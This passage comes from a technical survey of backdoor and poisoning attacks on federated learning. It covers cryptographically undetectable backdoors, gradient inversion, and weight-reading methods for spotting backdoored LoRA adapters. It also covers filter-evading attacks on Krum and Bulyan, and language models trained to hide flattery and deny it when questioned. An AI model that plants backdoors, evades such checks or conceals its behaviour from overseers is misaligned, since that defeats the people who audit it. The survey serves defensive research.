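Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that undetected attacks do little harm, and they prove that an undetected participant can shift the final model only by an amount proportional to the detection threshold. The four attacks that were never detected reversed the gradients or flipped some of their signs. They raised the model's loss from 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99, which at worst increases its perplexity from about 46 to 54. That harm is small compared with the other gradient attacks, which could push the loss above 10 when nobody was checking,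 but an operator would still want to avoid it.

The argument also applies only to attacks meant to disrupt training. A backdoor may need only a small change to the model, as Wang and colleagues' work on rare inputs showed, so limiting the size of undetected changes does not rule one out. The paper lists backdoors among the threats that SENTINEL does not address.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

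All the behavioural tests above use ordinary inputs. Suppose a trigger phrase occurs in one input in a million. A test on 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of including it, and one wrong answer among 10,000 would not stand out. BaFFLe can still detect a backdoor that disturbs the model's other answers, but a careful attacker will try to avoid this. Andreina and colleagues point out that a defender can't measure a backdoor's success rate, because only the attacker knows which inputs to try.

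Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some settings no practical amount of testing would reveal a backdoor. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

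Their first theorem covers a tester who can run the model but not look inside it. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, for every training method there is a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect. Most modern cryptography also assumes that such functions exist. The construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component to the model that looks for a valid signature in the input and changes the output when it finds one. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original is as hard as forging a signature.

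The second theorem holds even if the tester can see every weight and all the training data, but it covers only a simple kind of model. The model has a single hidden layer that has random weights and applies a cosine function, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker runs the correct algorithm on the correct data but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can tell this model from one made without the pattern.

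This matters for verified training too, because a proof that someone ran the right program on the right data is not enough if that person also chose the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the randomness, that the trainer prove it was generated properly, or that several parties generate it together.

Later work extends the result to deeper networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes how to hide a backdoor so that even a tester with unlimited computing power has little chance of telling the backdoored model from a clean one. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical. The result applies only to networks that start with a fixed random layer that compresses the input, and whose remaining layers don't stretch or shrink distances too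 much.

These theorems concern someone who trains the whole model, so they don't transfer easily to federated learning. The server averages each client's changes with those of other clients. It also fixes the model's structure, so a client can't add a signature checker as a new component and would have to build one out of existing parameters. The server normally chooses the random starting weights too, so the second theorem gives clients more reason to worry about a dishonest server than it gives the server to worry about dishonest clients. But in federated learning too, a clean test result can't prove that a model has no backdoor, however thorough the test.

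*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) sets a limit in the other direction, for attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on labelled examples installs a trigger rule in the model, the training procedure has learned that rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to recover it. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance level when it was hard.

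The limit applies to data poisoning, not to model poisoning, in which a client can write the weights directly. This is another reason to verify the work, because a client restricted to honest training on mislabelled data could not use cryptography to hide a trigger. The defender would still need a representative set of inputs that do and do not trigger the backdoor, and an operator may have no such examples until someone has used the backdoor.

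### After the attack comes to light

An operator who discovers a backdoor can return to an earlier version of the model. BaFFLe does this automatically, one round at a time. If the operator discovers the backdoor months later, they have to know when the attack began, and going back that far also discards everything honest clients have contributed since. Retraining from scratch without the dishonest clients removes the need to know when the attack began, but for a phone model it could take thousands of rounds.

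*FedRecover* (2022) describes a way to retrain with less computation. The server keeps a history of the shared models and the clients' updates during normal training. Once it has identified the malicious clients, it uses this history to estimate honest updates for the recovered model, rather than having clients recompute all of them. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 defences and found no other that repairs a model after training by estimating updates in this way.

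The history takes up a lot of space. One update to the 2016 word model is about 20 megabytes at four bytes per number, so 1,000 rounds with 100 clients each would fill two terabytes. The server must also see and store individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

Recovery also requires a correct list of the malicious clients. If the server misses one, that client's old updates stay in the history it uses for the repair. The paper leaves open how well the method would work against an attacker who planned for training, detection and recovery together.

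An operator can get some protection without finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers, so that a small change to the input can no longer flip the result. The operator has to know roughly how large a change the trigger makes. If the attacker can use a larger one without anyone noticing, the method guarantees nothing. Adding more noise to compensate makes the model worse for everyone.

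## Can a person or a model read what an update does?

The server would need far less filtering and testing if someone could look at an update and tell what it was for. People can often do this with training data. If a client trains on a photograph of a green car labelled "bird", a moderator who sees the photograph and its label will spot the mistake at once. But the server receives only the gradient computed from the photograph, which might begin 0.0031, −0.0007, 0.0012 and continue for several million more numbers. Nobody can tell by looking at those numbers that the photograph showed a car or that its label was wrong.

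The list is non-semantic in this sense, but it still contains information about the photograph, and computers can extract some of it. To detect poisoning, they would have to extract enough to recognise a false update, even when the attacker expects the updates to be checked.

### Why the numbers have no fixed meaning

In most neural networks, no single parameter stands for anything a person would recognise. t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box* explains that a network spreads even a simple concept over many neurons, and that one neuron can help represent several unrelated things. A person therefore can't translate a 0.002 increase in the 2,417,003rd parameter into a statement such as "the model is now more likely to answer 'bird'".

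Many different lists of weights can also produce the same behaviour. In a network with one hidden layer of eight tanh units, reordering the units along with their connections leaves every output unchanged. Because tanh(−a) = −tanh(a), so does reversing the sign of all the weights going into and out of a unit. These changes can be combined in 8! × 2⁸ ways, so about ten million different lists of weights compute the same function.

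LoRA adapters have infinitely many equivalent forms, as Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, point out. Call the adapter's two matrices B and A. For any invertible matrix G,

**(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA**

so the two pairs look different but change the model in the same way. With single numbers in place of matrices, 2 × 3 and 1 × 6 are the same update.

Federated learning removes some of this ambiguity because every client in a round starts from the same model. The fifth unit in one honest client's copy still corresponds to the fifth unit in another's, so the server can average and compare their updates. But a dishonest client can pick any equivalent form of an adapter, and its choice can change the server's result. For example, if one client sends the factors 2 and 3 and another sends 1 and 6, both updates equal 6, but a server that averages the factors separately gets 1.5 × 4.5 = 6.75.

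An update also blends many examples. A batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, so a value of 1.0 could come from two examples with values of 1.0, or from one with 3.0 and one with −1.0. In McMahan and colleagues' digit experiment, each update combined 300 of these averages.

An update's effect also depends on the model that receives it. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input x by two parameters, a and b, so its output is a · b · x. A client sends an update that adds 1 to a and leaves b unchanged. For x = 1, the output rises by 2 if b is 2, falls by 2 if b is −2, and stays the same if b is 0. The server has the model, so it can calculate such effects, but only for the inputs it tests.

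### Recovering training data from a gradient

In one simple case, the server can get the photograph back. Take an image classifier with a single layer. It scores each class c by multiplying the pixel values x by a list of weights w_c and adding a number b_c, then turns the scores into probabilities p_c. If a client computes its gradient on one picture, calculus gives

**gradient for w_c = (p_c − y_c) · x**

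**gradient for b_c = p_c − y_c**

where y_c is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for every other class. Dividing the first by the second gives x, which is the picture. The label is visible as well, because p_c − y_c is negative only for the labelled class.

For example, suppose the picture has just two pixels, 0.2 and 0.8. The client has labelled it "bird", and the model gives "bird" a probability of 0.1. The gradient for b is then −0.9, and the gradient for the weights is (−0.18, −0.72). Dividing the weights' gradient by the gradient for b gives (0.2, 0.8), the original pixels. With a full-sized picture, a moderator could see that the recovered image shows a car but is labelled "bird".

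Deeper networks usually need a search instead of a division. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced the standard method, which researchers now call gradient inversion. Someone who has the shared model w and a client's gradient g starts with a random picture x′ and label y′. They compute the gradient that this pair would produce and adjust the pair to reduce the mismatch:

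**minimise ‖∇L(w; x′, y′) − g‖² over x′ and y′**

where ∇L is the gradient of the model's error. If the mismatch gets close to zero, x′ is often a close copy of the client's picture. Gradients clearly do carry content, which is why many systems hide individual updates from the server.

With two pictures in the batch, the division above returns a blend of both. The search also becomes harder as the batch grows. For one of McMahan and colleagues' clients, with 600 images of 28 by 28 pixels, it would have to find 470,400 pixel values.

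Local training adds another difficulty because the formula compares gradients at one known set of parameters, while that client's update is the sum of 300 steps, each starting from different parameters. The server has only the parameters from before the first step and after the last, so it would have to simulate the entire local training run to check a guess. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* found that the method works on image models only under restrictive conditions.

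Inversion might expose a data poisoner who runs the official program, since the mislabelled photograph did produce part of the update. It is much less useful against model poisoning, because a forged update need not come from any data. The attacker in the toy case just sent −20. A search on a forged update still returns whichever pictures come closest, and these could look like noise or like ordinary photographs. A large remaining mismatch does not reliably indicate forgery, because the search also leaves one for most honest updates, which involve large batches and many local steps.

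### Heat maps

People find pictures easier to judge than lists of numbers, so some researchers turn weights or updates into heat maps, in which colour represents size. The simplest version colours the weights themselves, which works well when each weight corresponds to a known position in the input.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, give an example with small networks that play video games on a ten-by-ten board. Each weight in the first layer belongs to one square and one kind of object. When they coloured each square by the size of its weights, the paddle in Breakout appeared along the bottom row, and the corridors of Pac-Man's maze were visible. These pictures appear because, during training, weights for squares where an object never appears stay close to their small starting values.

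The maps showed where things were, but not the rules. For a network trained to play Whac-A-Mole, the map clearly showed the nine holes, but not that the player whacks a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action.

Neither a language model nor the deeper layers of an image model can be drawn as a coloured board. *A Novel Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (2024) uses a different kind of map, showing which parts of an image a client's model responds to. A second network processes the maps to make unusual ones stand out, and the server flags a client whose maps look suspicious over several rounds. The paper reports perfect detection on two image datasets.

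Such a map shows only how the model handles the image the server chooses, so it won't show how the model handles green cars unless the server tries one. Even the right image may not reveal an attack. In 2018, Bhagoji and colleagues made similar visual explanations for honest and malicious models and found them almost indistinguishable. Waiting for several suspicious rounds also doesn't help when a phone takes part only once.

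### Training a model to describe a weight difference

Language models can describe text and pictures, so researchers have tried training them to describe changes to weights. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, published a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning in October 2025. It starts from models whose secrets the researchers already know:

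1. They fine-tune many copies of a base model, each with a different known change. Call the copies M₁, M₂ and so on.
2. For each copy, they write the correct answer yᵢ to a question q, such as "What topic were you trained on?"
3. They train one extra LoRA adapter, A, so that every copy gives its correct answer when they add A to it.
4. They add A to a model with an unknown change and ask the same question.

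In step 3, the training minimises the average over all copies of

**−log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ + A)**

which is small when each copy gives its correct answer a high probability. The changed model then describes itself, and nobody has to interpret its weights by eye.

For the main test, the researchers made 4,760 weight differences. Each caused a model to bring up a hidden topic, such as American basketball, only when the user's message began with a particular code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 weight differences and tested it on the other 100, which had new topics. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

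The adapter scored 4.76 on average, compared with 1.38 for a baseline in which each model was asked 20 ordinary questions without the code and another model guessed the topic. The adapter still scored 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random place in the message, a kind of trigger it had not been trained on.

This is the best evidence so far that a weight difference can reveal a backdoor that ordinary questioning would miss. But the hidden behaviours were all created with the same method, and the answer was always a short topic, never the trigger itself. Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to summarise the news stories a model had learned. It did well, but an adapter trained for either task was essentially useless for the other, so a server would have to guess in advance what kind of hidden change to look for.

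In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (September 2026) tried to build a more general reader by training a full copy of Qwen3-14B, an open model with about 14 billion parameters, to describe any update they temporarily added to its weights. The training data included more than 8,000 facts and a similar number of behaviours, and the question put to the reader gave no hint of the subject. On updates the reader had not seen, at least one of 100 attempted descriptions was correct for 2% of facts and 16% of behaviours.

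Those figures overstate how useful the Reader would be to an inspector. The researchers knew the right answer and could check whether it was among the 100 descriptions, but an inspector at the server would not know which description, if any, was right.

In a quarter of the Reader's training cases, the update was empty or random, and the correct response was that there was nothing to report. According to the paper, earlier readers readily invent descriptions for updates that contain no information. Federated learning would need this training because a server that inspects thousands of honest updates must rarely report a backdoor that isn't there.

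The updates contained more information than the Reader's descriptions conveyed. On average, the Reader gave each token of a correct description about 13% more probability with the matching update than with another update of the same type. A server might therefore do better by checking each update against a list of feared behaviours than by asking for an open-ended description. Chen, Lin and Shao used this signal to edit models but did not try it for screening.

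### Running the changed model

These readers run the changed model, which seems to matter a great deal. Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, turned instruction documents into LoRA adapters and then tried to recover the documents. One system, using only the weights, matched all 37 test adapters to their documents from a list of 237.

Writing out the contents was much harder. One system built to do this received an encoding of the adapter's weights, along with keywords and similar instructions that had been looked up using the adapter. It recovered 22.7% of the document's key instructions. When the researchers encoded a different adapter's weights instead, it still recovered 22.5%, so the encoding contributed almost nothing. One reason may be that adapters for different skills were mostly alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88.

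When the researchers ran the adapter inside its base model and trained a small writer on top, recovery rose to between 39% and 44%. With the wrong adapter, it fell below 2%. The strongest results came from adapters that had stored the document's text during training. When an adapter had learned only from answers that followed the instructions, however, trained writers recovered 1% to 2%. A backdoor is more like this second kind of adapter, because an attacker trains the model to behave a certain way and has no reason to include a description of the behaviour.

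A changed model's internal activations can also reveal what it learned. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models' activations on random web text before and after fine-tuning, averaging the difference over the first few tokens. The difference pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, it suggested words such as "Culinary". An AI agent with these clues was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models.

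Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the clues. The attacker described by Bagdasaryan and colleagues already mixes ordinary examples with backdoored ones, so the attacker might leave few clues even without trying to hide them.

Models that have learned to conceal their behaviour are even harder to read. In *WaXup*, a Google DeepMind paper from November, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) improved on Goel and colleagues' method by averaging pairs of fine-tuned models and training the reader to describe both changes at once. They tested it on 56 models that had hidden behaviours, such as flattery, and had learned not to admit to them. The share of correct self-reports rose by 4.7 percentage points, to about 20%. In the hardest setting, it rose by less than half a percentage point and stayed below 10%.

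Training a reader on averaged updates is promising for federated learning because the server's combined update is also an average. But a reader that can separate two changes may still fail to separate 50, most of which come from honest clients and are much alike.

### Detecting a backdoor without describing it

A yes-or-no answer could also be enough for a server. Some properties of an adapter are easy to predict from its weights. Han and colleagues first converted each adapter to a standard form, so that equivalent versions look the same, and then trained a network to predict the adapter's score on a test of science questions. The predictions correlated at 0.99 with the real scores. The same approach was only somewhat better than chance at identifying which emotions featured in an adapter's training text.

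Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, looked for backdoors directly. They reasoned that a backdoor linking one trigger to one response is a simple change, so it should be concentrated in a few directions. A matrix's singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how strongly it acts in each of its independent directions. One of their measures is the share belonging to the largest:

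**E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)**

Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give E = 0.8, while 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4. The researchers calculated this and four other statistics for each of four matrices in one layer, giving 20 numbers per adapter. A simple classifier then learned to separate clean adapters from backdoored ones.

For each of three families of language model, the researchers trained the classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on 50 more of each, and it made no mistakes. However, the backdoors in the test used the same two kinds of trigger as those in training, and they assumed the attacker does not adapt to the classifier.

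Fifty clean adapters are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. With no false alarms among 50, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would mean flagging up to 60 honest phones in a round of 1,000.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found another statistic that perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that detects malicious prompts. The statistic measures how unevenly an adapter changes the different parts of the model. On a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, it ranked a random backdoored adapter above a random clean one only 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

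At the larger size, the adapters' random starting values affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did. Adapter size also affected it, so a threshold set for one adapter size caught no backdoors in smaller adapters and flagged every clean larger adapter. An operator can recalibrate the threshold for a known model and adapter size, but only with examples of clean and backdoored adapters.

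### Large models that read raw weights

On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that a general-purpose model could read weights without special training. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as plain text, and it could tell what game each network played without running the network or any code. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* notes that the networks Astra read and repaired were thousands of times smaller than Astra.

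Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, repeated the experiments within days. Astra identified the right game in all 12 attempts, and its accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the weights, so it was using the weights. With new games the team designed, it recovered much the same information as a heat map. It found the holes in Whac-A-Mole but incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them.

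They then gave Astra a task closer to catching a poisoner. They trained pairs of small language models, one clean and one that produced gibberish after a secret keyword, and asked which was poisoned. They tried a similar test with pairs of LoRA adapters. Astra could read the files but could not run code:

| What Astra had to identify | Correct |
|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
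| A clean model poisoned by a little extra training | 7 of 10 |
| An adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter with a backdoor, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 |
| An adapter with a backdoor, extra-high effort | 17 of 32 |

The second row is the closest to federated learning, where an update is also a small change to a shared model. Guessing would give seven or more correct answers out of ten about one time in six. The results for backdoored adapters were no better than chance. Astra never found a trigger, and its explanations were wrong even when its choices were correct. In the first test, it misidentified rare tokens that had probably come from the gibberish as the keyword. Astra also had the information that one of each pair was bad, which a server inspecting an update would not have.

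Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar gap between calculation and meaning in another leading model, Claude Opus 5.5. Claude used the stored statistics of an image classifier with about 125,000 parameters to work out that the classifier had trained for only about three steps. Claude also found that a network trained on CIFAR-10 divided its ten outputs into two groups, which were in fact vehicles and animals.

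When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude still found the two groups, but every pair of classes it then interpreted was wrong, apparently because it took the names from its memory of CIFAR-10's usual order. It also misidentified networks trained on fast-food pictures as CIFAR-10 networks. A reader like this could explain an attack in confident, familiar terms that have nothing to do with what the update does.

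Other results also suggest that subtle behaviour is hard to read. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarises an earlier report by Takehi and colleagues, in which Astra could not tell from the weights which of two small language models was a flatterer. It succeeded with all three pairs when it could run prompts and see which words the models attended to. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several models on 42 tasks and found that the best could read small networks but could not yet repair language models.

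### Reading or calculating?

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested whether seeing a network's weights helps to explain what it computes. They trained networks on simulated patients to predict death after a brain haemorrhage, and planted an unusual relationship in some of the networks. In one kind, the risk began to climb when a particular laboratory value passed 6, and in another, it rose only when two values were both high. They then asked Astra to explain what each network computed.

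Without tools, Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it found the first kind of relationship in all three runs but the second in only one of three, and its estimates of the relationships' strength varied widely. In the failed runs, Astra reported that it could not complete its planned calculation and instead described the network's behaviour around one typical patient.

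Astra's result did not depend on a familiar arrangement of numbers. Liu and Yang rearranged the hidden units of two very small networks and reversed half of the signs, which changed every weight but not the function. Astra still found the same relationships, with almost the same strengths.

With a tool for running calculations, the model found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. In 12 of those runs, the tool gave it only the network's predictions, not its weights. The model was also tested on a network whose training records understated deaths among women farmers over 65, much as a poisoned hospital's records might. With the tool, it identified the group in all six runs, including three in which it didn't have the weights.

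Liu and Yang conclude that the ability to calculate helps, but access to the weights does not. This is convincing for their networks, which had at most 20 inputs, few enough for Astra to explore thoroughly. The biased group also made up about 4% of patients, so it was far easier to find than a secret trigger would be. A five-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be any of 10²⁰ phrases, and a tester can try only a tiny fraction of them.

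Goel and colleagues' adapter, however, could identify a hidden topic without being given the trigger, while ordinary questions almost never brought the topic up. For backdoors, then, the weights may contain information that a tester could not realistically get from the model's answers.

### One client's update in a single round

None of these experiments tested a reader on an attacker's updates in federated learning, which would be harder for several reasons. A trained reader works only with the base model it learned on, and that model changes every round when clients train the whole model. Federated fine-tuning with LoRA is a better fit because the base model stays frozen. The server could add a client's change to the current shared adapter and query the result.

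The size of the change also affects how easily an update can be read. Goel and colleagues' weight differences came from completed fine-tuning runs, and Chen, Lin and Shao discarded updates that had failed to teach the intended fact or behaviour. One round of honest training may change a model much less. An attacker who takes part in every round can build a backdoor gradually, so that no single update contains a working one. Model replacement should be easier to read, because the attacker has to deliver the entire backdoor at once. But clipping already restricts this attack, so there is less need to detect it by reading updates.

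Goworek and colleagues' test with a little extra training and Lelle's results on the larger model both suggest that ordinary variation among honest updates can mask a small malicious change, even when nobody is trying to hide it.

The biggest gap in these studies is that almost all the meaningful updates came from ordinary training, whereas a model poisoner can set an update's values directly. If the base model and the reader are public, the attacker can also test an update on them before sending it. *WaXup* comes closest to testing a determined opponent, and even the improved reader was right only about a fifth of the time in that test. The test models had learned to hide their behaviour when questioned, but had not been trained against that particular reader.

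Reading is therefore more promising for the shared model than for individual updates. Before release, an operator could compare the model with a trusted earlier version. By then, a backdoor has to be complete enough to work, and averaging over many rounds should have cancelled some of the differences between honest clients. The operator would also have time to run a slow reader, since it would run once instead of thousands of times per round. The operator could stop the release after a warning, but the warning would not identify the client responsible.

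## Can statistics tell an attack from honest variation?

A server that cannot interpret an update can still compare it with the others. This is easy in the toy case, because −20 is far from the honest values of about 1.0. But real updates have millions of entries, and honest clients' values differ slightly in every one. A dishonest client's values can differ by no more than that and still reverse the training, if all the small differences push the model the same way.

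### Distance in a million dimensions

Take a model with a million parameters and five clients. A client with unlimited data would send 0.01 for every parameter, and this is the update the server would like to have. Honest clients have limited data, so each of their numbers differs from 0.01 at random, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The distance between an honest update and the ideal one is then about

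**√(1,000,000 × 0.07²) = 1,000 × 0.07 = 70**

By the same calculation, the ideal update has a length of only 10, so an honest update consists mostly of noise.

Suppose the fifth client is dishonest and sends 0.01 − 0.07 = −0.06 for every parameter. This update is also 70 from the ideal one. The server doesn't know the ideal update, so it can only measure distances between clients' updates. These don't reveal the false update, because it is about √(70² + 70²) = 99 from any honest one, and two honest updates are about as far apart. Clipping doesn't help either, because the false update's length is 60, less than the roughly 71 of an honest one.

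In the average, the false update lowers every parameter by 0.07 / 5 = 0.014. The expected result is 0.01 − 0.014 = −0.004, so the model moves backwards.

The honest clients' updates are just as far from the ideal update as the attacker's, but their errors mostly cancel. In any single parameter, those errors leave the average off by about 0.028, twice the attacker's 0.014. About half of these errors are positive and half negative, so over a million parameters they add up to only about 28 in either direction. The useful part of the average adds up to 10,000, and the attacker's part to −14,000. Some parameters still move the right way by chance, but the model as a whole almost certainly gets worse.

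Taking the median of each parameter is slightly worse than averaging here. The attacker's −0.06 is usually near the bottom of the five numbers, so the median tends to be the second-lowest honest value, which lowers the result by about 0.018 on average.

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) points out that an attacker can also use the same freedom to concentrate the error in one parameter. Distance combines the differences across all parameters, so many small differences can produce the same distance as one large one. In the million-parameter example, an attacker could match the ideal update in 999,999 parameters and be wrong by 70 in the last. That error is a thousand times the honest standard deviation, but the distance from the ideal update is still 70, about the same as for an honest update. With four million parameters,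 the attacker could be wrong by 140, because the possible error grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Krum's guarantee of convergence does not prevent this.

Their remedy, Bulyan, uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates. For each parameter, it then averages only the selected values closest to the median, which removes the error of 70. It needs at least 4f + 3 clients to withstand f dishonest ones.

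Bulyan's guarantee is not supposed to weaken as models grow, but *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that this depends on the strong assumption that honest updates stay within a fixed distance of each other, however many parameters the model has. If that distance grows with the square root of the model's size, as it does in the example, Bulyan's error is of the same order as Krum's.

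### Small shifts against real filters

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) tested attacks of this kind on the filters of the time. The attackers estimated the average and spread of honest updates from their own clients' data, so they didn't need to see other clients' updates. The main test used 51 clients and a CIFAR-10 model with about a million parameters, and all clients drew their data from the same source.

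About 20% of the clients shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. The relative drop from the model's 59.6% accuracy without an attack was 28% under plain averaging, which has no filter, and larger under all three filters (45% for the trimmed mean, 52% for Bulyan and 66% for Krum).

Krum's result follows from how it scores updates. Suppose ten of the 51 clients send the same false update, one standard deviation from the average in every parameter, and count the squared distance between two honest updates as 2. Krum scores each update against its 39 nearest neighbours, so an honest update scores 39 × 2 = 78. A false one has nine exact copies at distance zero and only 30 other neighbours, so it scores 60, and Krum selects the update with the lowest score. The server then discards every honest update from that round, whereas plain averaging would at least dilute the false ones.

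The same approach can plant a backdoor. With 12 dishonest clients, Baruch and colleagues taught the CIFAR-10 model to give a fixed answer whenever a small bright square appeared in the corner of a picture:

| Rule | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 52.5% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 51.9% | 84.3% |

This doesn't make averaging safe. With stronger settings on the MNIST digits, the backdoor succeeded every time under averaging, and an attacker who expects averaging can use model replacement.

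These models were weak by today's standards, and the attack did more damage on the harder task. When the researchers shifted every client's update by 1.5 standard deviations, with no filter, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 77.8% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 17.5% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the difference to honest clients agreeing more on an easy task, which leaves less room for an attacker.

Newer filters also have blind spots, as the 2026 results for AlignIns and SENTINEL showed.

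### When honest clients have different data

The honest clients in the worked example differed only by chance. But a hospital with unusual patients differs from the others in the same way every round, so its update can closely resemble a deliberate shift.

This is why Karimireddy and colleagues could prove that no method removes the remaining error of about δζ². As before, δ is the dishonest share of clients. ζ² is a limit on the average squared difference between one honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves. For any training method, there is a set of clients on which

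**expected excess loss ≥ constant · δζ² / μ**

**expected squared length of the remaining gradient ≥ constant · δζ²**

A small example shows where this limit comes from. Ten hospitals train a model with one parameter. Nine have data for which the best value is 0, while the tenth reports gradients consistent with a best value of 1. The best compromise is 0.1 if the tenth hospital is honest and has a different scanner, but the best value is 0 if it is lying. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to choose the same value. Choosing 0 ignores the data of an honest hospital, while choosing 0.1 lets a lying one move the parameter toward 1. Choosing 0.05 leaves an error of 0.05 in either case.

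With μ = 1, the honest hospitals' gradients in the first case have ζ² = 0.09. One in ten hospitals may be dishonest, so δ = 0.1 and δζ² = 0.009. The squared gradient remaining at 0.05 is 0.0025, a little over a quarter of δζ², which is the kind of error the theorem describes.

The copying attack described earlier is an extreme form of the same problem. The false update is identical to one an honest client sent, so any test of its numbers that rejects it will also reject the original.

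The theorem covers the worst case and assumes that the server knows only what the clients send. In practice, a consortium could call the tenth hospital and ask about its scanner, and a server may have trusted data of its own.

The exception for large models, described earlier, has a precise condition. Karimireddy and colleagues require the squared disagreement between honest clients to be at most B² times the squared length of their average gradient, with

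**B² < 1 / (60cδ)**

where c is the constant in their definition of a robust rule. If c is 1 and a tenth of clients are dishonest, an honest gradient can typically differ from the average by no more than about 41% of the average's length. With 1% dishonest, it can differ by about 129%. The first condition would be hard to meet in a consortium whose members treat very different patients, and the second is much easier.

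### The 2025 benchmark

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested each attack in their 2025 benchmark against each defence on two image datasets, with two training methods and either similar or differing client data, for a total of 2,040 settings. They conclude that almost no defence is robust when clients' data differ.

The next table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies, averaged over the model-poisoning attacks, which were all untargeted. Clients either took one training step per round or trained for longer before sending their updates. DnC finds the direction in which updates vary most and removes those that lie farthest along it.

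| Rule | One step, similar data | One step, differing data | Longer training, similar data | Longer training, differing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 57.4% | 51.1% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Krum | 65.8% | 43.9% | 73.7% | 57.5% |
| Bulyan | 64.5% | 43.3% | 72.7% | 71.4% |
| Median | 71.4% | 61.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Norm clipping | 65.8% | 63.5% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| FLAME | 74.6% | 51.7% | 75.3% | 68.0% |
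| DnC | 75.2% | 52.3% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| FLTrust | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.7% | 70.8% |

The results with one step per round support their conclusion. When clients' data differed, DnC and FLAME each lost about 23 points, and Krum and Bulyan scored below plain averaging. Only FLTrust, which has its own trusted data, stayed close to 70%.

The conclusion looks too harsh when clients train locally for longer. DnC then lost only about one point, and the median and Bulyan did almost as well. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that several local steps smooth out small deviations and make large ones easier to spot. But on MNIST, DnC fell from 97.6% to 74.5% even with longer training, so an operator can't rely on it.

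The tests of data poisoning and backdoors show the cost of choosing a strict or a loose filter. These are the CIFAR-10 averages for clients with differing data and one step per round:

| Rule | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 44.6% | 9.4% |
| Bulyan | 46.8% | 13.8% |
| FLAME | 51.6% | 17.7% |
| FLTrust | 65.9% | 45.9% |
| Norm clipping | 74.7% | 52.6% |
| Geometric median | 75.8% | 38.9% |

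The strict filters stopped most attacks but produced a much worse model, because they also discarded or outvoted honest clients with unusual data. The looser rules kept those clients' contributions but let in far more attacks. No defence in the benchmark had both high accuracy and a low attack success rate in this setting.

### How defence papers test their own filters

Individual papers usually report better results than this. In their 2025 review of 50 defence papers, Khan and colleagues found several practices, besides relying on MNIST, that make a defence look stronger than it is. About 40% of the papers used simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels. Around half gave all clients similar data. Only 24% tested the cross-device setting, and only 4% reported results for individual clients.

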